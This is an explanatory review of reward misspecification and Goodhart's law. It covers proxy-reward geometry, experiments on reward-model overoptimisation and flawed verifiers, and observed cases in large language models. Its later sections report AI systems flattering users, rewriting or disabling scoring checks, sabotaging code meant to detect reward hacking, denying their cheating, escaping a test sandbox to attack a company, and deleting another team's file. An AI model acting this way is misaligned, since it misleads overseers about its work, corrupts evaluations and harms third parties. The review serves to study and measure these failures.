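To find out how common overshoot is, Karwowski and colleagues simulated four kinds of environment:

- grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, where the agent moves towards a corner
- smaller grids with a cliff along one edge, where the agent can slip and fall
- environments with random transitions and up to 512 states
- branching trees, in which some branches end and others lead back to the start

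For each environment, they drew two random reward functions. They used one as V and blended it with the other in different proportions to create ten proxies. They then calculated policies for each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure. At low pressure, the agent acted almost at random. As the pressure rose, it came closer to the best policy for the proxy U. They varied the pressure in two ways, and the choice of method made little difference.

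Their measure of overshoot is the highest V reached as pressure increases minus V at maximum pressure, with V scaled from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best. In the triangle at 60 degrees, this drop is 0.54. V dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases.

Overshoot was therefore fairly common in these environments, but the figure is not an estimate for real AI systems. It depends on how the researchers generated and blended the rewards, and designers do not choose proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one. The figure also counts every drop, however small, and most were small. In follow-up tests on random environments, the average drop was typically about 1% to 3% of the full scale. These averages appear to include cases with no drop, so some individual drops were much larger.

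Proxies at a wider angle from V had larger drops on average, and V peaked earlier. But the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop, as expected if the positions of the boundaries matter as much as they do in the triangle. The number of states had no significant effect. The number of actions and the discount factor had detectable effects, but each explained less than 1% of the variation.

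The paper also traces the whole process in an environment with two states and two actions, where the policies form a flat shape. V did not drop under one proxy, but under another the policy reached the boundary and moved to a different corner, so V rose and then fell. The text swaps the two proxies' distances from V, but the reward tables show that the more distant proxy caused the drop.

### A tiny angle with the worst result

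The safe angle depends on the triangle's shape. If the right-hand corner were at (20, 0) instead of (2, 0), the switch would come at 2.9 degrees instead of 26.6. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a simple environment in which the possible policies form a very flat triangle like this.

The environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns nothing. To reach a valuable goal, it must pass through an intermediate state that has a reward of -1. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state for a long time. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

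Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, and a full round takes 100 steps, including one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Repeating the round earns (100 − 1)/100, or 0.99 points per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 point per step, which is the worst possible result. Suppose also that a proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1.02 points instead of −1. Repeating the round then earns 1.01 proxy points per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1.02. The policy that maximises the proxy is therefore the worst one under the true reward, even though the angle between the two rewards is only about one degree.

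Marklund and colleagues argue that this kind of error is natural because people often choose things for what they lead to. Someone may dislike vegetables but eat them to stay healthy. A system that learns from these choices could infer that the person enjoys vegetables and serve more of them, instead of looking for healthier versions of food the person likes. The paper proves that a common method of learning rewards can make this mistake when people's choices reflect the future rewards they expect.

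The theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an agent can reach a valuable goal only rarely but can easily repeat an unrewarding step towards it. The three-state example alone shows that no fixed angle, however small, is safe in every environment.

### What the angle leaves out

John Wentworth, commenting on the blog post about Karwowski and colleagues' paper, objects that Goodhart's law is about failures of generalisation, not approximation. In his view, the typical proxy works well in familiar conditions and breaks down completely in others, as in the cobra effect, rather than being slightly wrong everywhere.

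One of the paper's authors replies that the difference lies in how people judge closeness. People usually compare a proxy with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, whereas the angle weights every combination of state and action equally, however rarely the agent meets it. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations with rewards of the same size, and ordinary behaviour involves only ten of them. If U and V agree on those ten and are unrelated on the other 990, the proxy looks perfect in ordinary use, but the angle is about 89 degrees. If they are exact opposites on those ten and agree on the rest, the proxy looks terrible, but the angle is only about 11 degrees.

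These figures ignore the adjustment for parts of the reward that do not affect how policies compare, but even with it, a designer cannot infer the angle from good performance in familiar conditions. The geometry still helps explain how a proxy that looked accurate can fail, since optimisation moves the policy towards combinations that ordinary behaviour rarely includes.

### How the training method changes the route

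Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly the steepest route through the polytope. Another commenter on their post doubts that this is true of language models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a reason to share this doubt. They study policy gradient methods, the main way to train language models by reinforcement learning. These methods adjust the numbers that determine how likely each answer is. In the simplest version of their model, training changes an answer's number at a rate of

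probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

An answer that is already common can therefore gain probability much faster than a better but rarer one. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 half the time, an excellent answer worth 1 in 1% of cases, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.26. The mediocre answer's number initially rises at a rate of 0.12, about 16 times as fast as the excellent answer's. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

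A mistake in the reward can prevent this. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of zero, the average proxy reward falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer's number rises. V can then improve faster than it would under the correct reward. For the same reason, giving credit for partly correct answers can slow progress if the model produces them far more often than fully correct ones.

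The formula also limits the harm from errors that affect only rare answers. Shang and colleagues compare training on U with training on V, starting from the same policy. They prove that the two policies stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if the starting probability of the wrongly scored answers is at most

2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B depends on how the model represents answers. The distance between the two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the wrongly scored answers can have a starting probability of up to about one in 2.2 million if T is 1, or about one in 49 billion if T is 2.

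Rare errors are therefore provably harmless only for a limited amount of training, and the guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. The two policies may stay close for much longer than the theorem guarantees. The theorem's setting is also much simpler than a real language model, with only one prompt and training steps that use the exact average over all possible answers.

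## Controlled experiments: true performance measured as optimisation increases

In most practical training, nobody can measure the true objective well enough to test these theories. In controlled experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing a reward in advance to serve as the true objective, V. They hide V from the agent, train the agent on a different reward, U, and record both as they increase the optimisation pressure. The results show whether V falls, when it starts to fall and how far. They cannot show how often designers make a given mistake, because the researchers chose the mistake.

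### From a boat race to nine flawed rewards

An early demonstration had only part of this design. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. This is a clear case of reward hacking, but the post describes only the finished behaviour, so it does not establish whether the agent first got better at finishing the race during training and then got worse.

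Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the pressure systematically in four simulated environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent controlled a few cars among others that drove like humans. In an epidemic simulator based on Austin, Texas, it could tighten, loosen or keep the rules on social distancing each day. It also gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies of three kinds:

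- Misweighting means that the proxy has the right components but the wrong balance between them, such as too small a penalty for sharp acceleration.
- An ontological error means that the proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commute time.
- An error of scope means that the proxy covers too small an area, such as speed near one junction instead of on the whole road network.

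They increased the optimisation pressure mainly by training larger neural networks. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Kind of error | Flaw in the proxy | V as the networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Acceleration penalised too little | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Lane changes penalised too little | Fell suddenly |
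| Traffic | Ontological | Speed replaces commute time | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the junction | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic | Misweighting | Health costs penalised too little | Did not fall |
| Epidemic | Ontological | Political cost ignored | Fell suddenly |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Smooth movement valued too little | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting added | Did not fall |
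| Diabetes | Ontological | Health risk replaces financial cost | Fell without a sudden change |

V fell in only one of the four misweighting cases but in four of the other five. This fits the economic models, in which a slightly wrong weight can do far less damage than a missing component. But nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a general rule.

Pan and colleagues also tested other kinds of optimisation pressure, each in a single environment. Longer training on the misweighted Riverraid proxy first raised V and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered V. In the traffic simulator, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely lowered V while U stayed about the same. More infection testing gave the epidemic agent better information, and V also fell slightly.

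### Why the falls were sudden

When average speed replaced commute time as the objective, the learned behaviour changed at a threshold in network size. Smaller networks learned to merge their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks learned to stop the car before it merged.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 drive at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 30 metres per second, which raises the average over all 21 cars to 28.6. On a 3 km trip, the average commute is 120 seconds if the car joins, but 267 seconds if it stops and takes an hour to complete the trip. A stopped car can lower average speed only by its share of the traffic, but the average commute keeps rising without limit the longer the car is delayed.

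The epidemic agent's behaviour changed in a similar way. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because strict rules are politically damaging when the public sees few signs of infection. In the diabetes case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. A patient who cared most about health might still prefer it, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the choice of V.

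More capable agents sometimes did better on both the proxy and the true reward, V. In one Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, and V was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe but scored no points.

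Pan and colleagues call a sudden fall a phase transition, and they warn that extrapolating from less capable agents would not predict it. This counts against the idea, based on the smooth angle model, that V's gains would shrink visibly before its peak. But each network was a separate agent, and the sudden falls came between network sizes, so they do not show that V would fall as abruptly while a single agent was training.

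*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in language models as well. In its coding environment, reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that could reason about what the automatic evaluator would accept. This suggests that true performance may fall suddenly because exploits that raise the reward require a skill that smaller models lack.

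A high correlation between U and V did little to prevent V from falling. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found it was positive in nearly every case, including several where V fell. It was usually lower after training than near the start, but still high. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed had a negative correlation.

### A reward model in place of people

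When the proxy is a reward model, measuring V accurately would take a very large number of human judgements. To avoid collecting these, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as V.

The researchers had a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They collected 100,000 such comparisons and used 90,000 to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model served as the proxy, U. The researchers optimised a policy against it, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. All the models came from the GPT-3 generation, and most policies had 1.2 billion parameters.

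With both methods, V rose at first and then fell while U kept rising. To compare the methods, Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence from the starting policy.

### How much optimisation best-of-n applies

The earlier formula for the divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Give each possible answer a rank, u, equal to the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it. If no two answers tie, a random answer's rank is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is the derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹.

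A single random answer has a density of 1, so n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio between an answer's probability under best-of-n and under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n selects:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

The average of ln u under the density n uⁿ⁻¹ is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence can be lower than this but never higher. Suppose a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability. At most, best-of-n can make the policy always give the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

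For large n, the formula is close to ln n − 1, so each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many candidates. OpenAI reports in *Measuring Goodhart's law* that, in settings such as summarising text, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before V started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates per prompt to reach the same distance, since ln 60,000 − 1 is about 10.

At small amounts of optimisation, best-of-n gains more reward per nat of KL divergence than reinforcement learning, because it diverges only by choosing higher-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning can also change a policy in ways that do not affect the score, which adds divergence but no reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. When they plotted V against U instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement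 learning reached a higher peak.

### The shape of the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit V well when distance is the square root of the divergence, d = √KL. If R is the gain in V over the starting policy, then

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the gain from moving, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The gain is measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

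Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. These values are made up, but they show how the curve behaves.

| Distance, d | KL divergence in nats | Candidates, n | Gain in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The curve is broad near its peak, so any n between about 150 and 22,000 gives at least 96% of the maximum gain. With these coefficients, a developer using best-of-n would need an n far above 22,000 to lose most of the benefit.

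The best-of-n formula has the same form as the earlier angle model, in which the benefit grew with distance and the harm grew with the square of the distance. With an angle of 5 degrees, that model corresponds to α = 0.996 and β = 0.0076. A telescope-like error would therefore produce such a curve, but other kinds of error could too.

For reinforcement learning, V peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, V peaks at 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36, and is back to its starting value at about 55 nats. Relative to the distance of the peak, V falls back over a longer distance than in best-of-n, but a training run can actually go that far.

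Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000 candidates, which makes it less likely that it fit the first measurements by chance.

The fall in V also shows that the simple model with normal, independent errors did not apply here, because V keeps rising in that model. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause was extremal failure, where optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model might keep favouring length well past the point where it helped.

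### What made a reward model hold up better

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In both methods, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak for a reward model of a given size.

A smaller β delays the peak and raises it. In the made-up best-of-n example, halving β to 0.1 would double the largest gain to 2.5 and move the peak to 25 nats. Reaching that peak would take 200 billion candidates, so V would rise throughout any practical search.

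More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved V substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data.

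Policy size had a less expected effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher V than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Yet V peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with a similar gap between U and V. In this experiment the more capable policy did not exploit the proxy any sooner, unlike the larger networks in the study by Pan and colleagues. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both policies had already learned to write, whereas Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the reward itself.

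### Repeating the experiment with newer models

Later work found the same rise and fall with other training methods. *RePO* (2025) trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. It used the policy's win rate according to GPT-4 as V, and measured distance by how strongly the policy had come to favour the better answers. Gao and colleagues' curve still fitted well.

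Gao and colleagues had not found a clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The highest V that each proxy reached grew roughly as √(ln M).

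They explain this with a model in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ. If a policy moves at most K nats, its gain is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. The data set a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. With p = 0.01, for instance, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations and 300,000 allow at most 4.2. In the second case, moving the policy more than 8.7 nats cannot raise the limit any further. The theorem therefore explains why extra optimisation eventually becomes useless, but not why it does harm.

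The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. However, Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best number of candidates for each proxy. A developer without access to V could not choose this number the same way and would usually do worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that compare two stories and write a verdict. They trained smaller judges to imitate the verdicts of a gold judge with 32 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak in true performance in seven of eight comparisons, and their performance then fell less than half as far on average.

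The fall was large in some runs. With one reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, dropped from 803 to 501 by the end. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would pick the best version over the final one about 85% of the time. In another test, a partly trained judge with 79% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82% accuracy.

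These results weaken the idea that a reward model's accuracy on held-out data determines how much optimisation it can withstand. Optimisation produces new stories, and a judge that is accurate on ordinary ones may be easy to mislead with these. The comparison does not prove that written reasoning caused the difference, because Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently.

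Policy size also mattered more than in the earlier study. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about training step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. The two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at around step 460. Gao and colleagues had compared peaks by divergence from the starting policy instead of by training steps, so both findings could be right if larger policies diverged faster.

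In a similar experiment, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A cheap AI judge decided which criteria each answer met. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from a different company graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for ordinary training.

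| Model size, in parameters | Medicine: highest score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: highest score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

V fell from its peak in all six cases. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked near step 240, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%.

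Yang and colleagues point out that a judge who is always too strict or too generous by the same amount could not make the two scores move in opposite directions. The stronger judge might still have become less accurate as the answers changed. But the later answers were more alike and closer to a template, which supports the view that the policy had learned to satisfy the rubric without answering better.

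Human preference data give some support to these results. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and used the other to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. This design detects errors specific to one half of the data, but not mistakes that the human judges made in both halves.

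### Rewards that a program can check

Developers increasingly train models on tasks where a program checks each answer, such as mathematics and coding. If the check is exact, U equals V and more optimisation should only help. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared an exact check with a learned one on a task where a model writes programs. Picking one program at random gave an average V of 0.079. Running 2,048 candidates and keeping the best raised V to 0.831. When a learned model chose instead, V peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104.

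Both methods selected from the same number of candidates, so the difference came from the quality of the check, not the amount of searching. Even after its performance fell, the learned check was slightly better than choosing at random.

However, many programmed checks are inexact. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a test environment in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution and the file that tests it. U is 1 if the test passes, and V is 1 only if the arithmetic is right. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a model on U alone in this environment, and the model quickly learned to rewrite the test instead of doing the arithmetic. A tenth of the example solutions in the experiment also cheated, so the model may not have had to discover the trick itself.

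Researchers disagree about how much such flaws matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts. In one, training still works despite a moderate number of checking errors, and any cheating comes from habits the model already had. In the other, training amplifies the cheating.

Separating random errors from errors that a model can learn to cause resolves much of the disagreement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which brings together many of these studies, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning. If a model can learn to trigger a wrong acceptance, V may stop improving early or collapse. The number of errors affects the size of the loss, but the kind of loss depends largely on whether the model can exploit them.

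*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing how reliably a trick worked. In one setting, including the word "python" could get a wrong answer accepted. When the trick always worked, performance collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, the model learned much more slowly, but performance did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model no longer used the trick. A likely reason is that when the trick always works, a wrong answer that uses it earns as much as a right one, so there is no extra reward for being right. When the trick works half the time, right answers earn twice as much on average as wrong answers that use it.

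The most precise measurements come from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), in which a model had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role. With only 124,416 possible cases, a computer could work out exactly which features decided each one.

V scored an explanation on the features it cited. Precision is the share of cited features that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant features that were cited. V was the harmonic mean of the two, with deductions for errors such as excessive length. If three features decided a case, an explanation that cited only those three would score 1. One that also cited five irrelevant features would have a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, and would score 0.55.

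The researchers then trained the model with deliberately flawed checkers. In the table, selection error is the chance, measured before training, that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations. V was 0.73 at the start.

| What the checker rewarded | Selection error | Checker's score after training | V after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V itself | 0% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
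| Recall only | 13% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 21% | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The checker that assessed only the decision was no better than chance at comparing explanations, but it did less harm than the two below it. The model already made the right decision almost every time, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all its answers earned the same reward and it learned nothing. The last two checkers never penalised irrelevant features, and the model learned to cite more of them. Random errors weakened the training signal, while a checker that confused similar features did no clear harm.

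Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test of the most harmful checker in ten further runs with different models and settings. The checker always led to a lower V than exact training, clearly so in seven runs, but the size of the difference varied and they could not explain why. This is also a weaker result than in the original experiment, where V fell below its starting value.

### Gold models are proxies too

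Experiments with exact rewards cover narrow tasks, such as arithmetic puzzles and sets of rules. For open-ended writing, V is usually another model's score, which has its own errors. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on judgements from people fooled by this would score it as a success.

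The creative-writing study shows how much a gold judge can miss. In one setting, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line at the stage the gold judge rated best. The judge was trained on votes from Reddit, a discussion site, and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time, but those votes were for stories written by people, not by an optimised policy. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the gold judge's favourite in only 42 of 80 cases.

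A proxy trained on the gold model's labels can copy the gold model's mistakes. The policy could then exploit a shared mistake that raises both scores, which would hide a fall in V. Errors in the gold model could also exaggerate a fall, if it gave low scores to unusual answers that people would like. The measured peak is therefore not a reliable estimate of where human approval would peak.

Fitted curves also become less reliable outside the range of the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula predicts a loss of 10 standard deviations at 100 nats, but Gao and colleagues tested it only up to about 10 nats. They say their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

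Even an excellent fit may not identify the right formula. For their smallest proxy with noiseless labels, Aouad and colleagues found that √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak V and ln M explained 99.0%. If the two formulas agreed exactly at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the predicted improvement from 600 to 3 billion would be 2.1 times the improvement over the tested range under √(ln M), and 2.5 times under ln M.

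More capable systems might not follow the curves. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the trends could break down once models were able to. A smooth curve fitted to weaker agents would miss changes like the sudden falls that Pan and colleagues observed.

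## Observations of large language models in training and use

Developers of commercial AI systems have no gold model to measure the true objective, V. When a deployed model behaves badly, an observer can usually describe the behaviour and guess which proxy rewarded it. Showing that the proxy caused it requires a comparison, such as repeating the training with a different reward, and few reported cases include one.

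### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model came to behave this way.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

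Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total as long as feedback has less than half the weight of the primary signal. Above that weight, training favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The explanation is plausible and comes from people who knew the training in detail, but it does not isolate the cause, because OpenAI does not describe an experiment that removed only the feedback signal. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

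The decision to launch relied on a similar proxy. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures in these trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so users' taste for flattery could raise both the training reward and the test result. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and trusted the favourable trial results over the testers.

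### Models that exploit their scoring code

A model can exploit a weakness in people's judgement by flattering them, while a model that can run code may be able to interfere with the scoring itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places these two behaviours at opposite ends of a scale that runs from exaggerating surface features to tampering with tests, logs and tools.

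In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported clear cases of tampering. In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to make a program run faster. The model searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, returned it as its own and disabled part of the timing check. This improved the measured running time, which was the proxy, without making the program faster.

In METR's tests, o3 cheated far more often on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, than on HCAST, a much larger set of mostly software tasks. It cheated in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench (about 30%) and 8 of 1,087 on HCAST (0.7%). METR suggested that the difference arose because models could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. The difference is some evidence that the proxy mattered, but the tasks also differed in other ways, including difficulty.

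In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that they knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's production training. One trick was to make a program exit early with a signal that the test software counted as success. The proxy was passing the tests, and the model learned to pass them without solving the problems.

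As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse on all six of the study's misalignment tests, none of which it had trained on. Misalignment began to rise at about the point where successful cheating passed 2% of training episodes. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they discouraged cheating in a comparison run in the same environments, misalignment did not rise.

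Because the environments were the same, the comparison is strong evidence that learning to cheat caused the wider misbehaviour. The damage also spread to tasks that the proxy never scored, whereas in the simple models a bad proxy lowers V only on the task being optimised. But the study cannot show how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers supplied the tricks and selected the weak environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment.

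### How often agents cheated in 2026

Cybersecurity tests often ask a model to break into a system and find a "flag", a string of characters hidden there. Finding the flag is a proxy for hacking skill, so a model that finds it on a website instead gets the point without demonstrating that skill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, looked for such cases in its results on 40 of these tasks. It found three for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models.

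Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a wider range of behaviour in July 2026. It classed a run as cheating if the model went outside the task or broke the rules, for example by looking up the answer, attacking a system that was not the target or probing the test software. All five models it tested did so. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese press report, gives the rates:

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
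|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 cases in 475 runs. Chance alone could easily produce gaps of two or three percentage points in a sample of that size, so the figures show no clear trend across the three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning also did not reveal every case.

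In the same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark left their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Faisal reports.

By December, the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a TechRadar story (Cawley, 2026). The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

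The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

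| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

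The differences among the top models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it less likely that developers trained their models on them. The company pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

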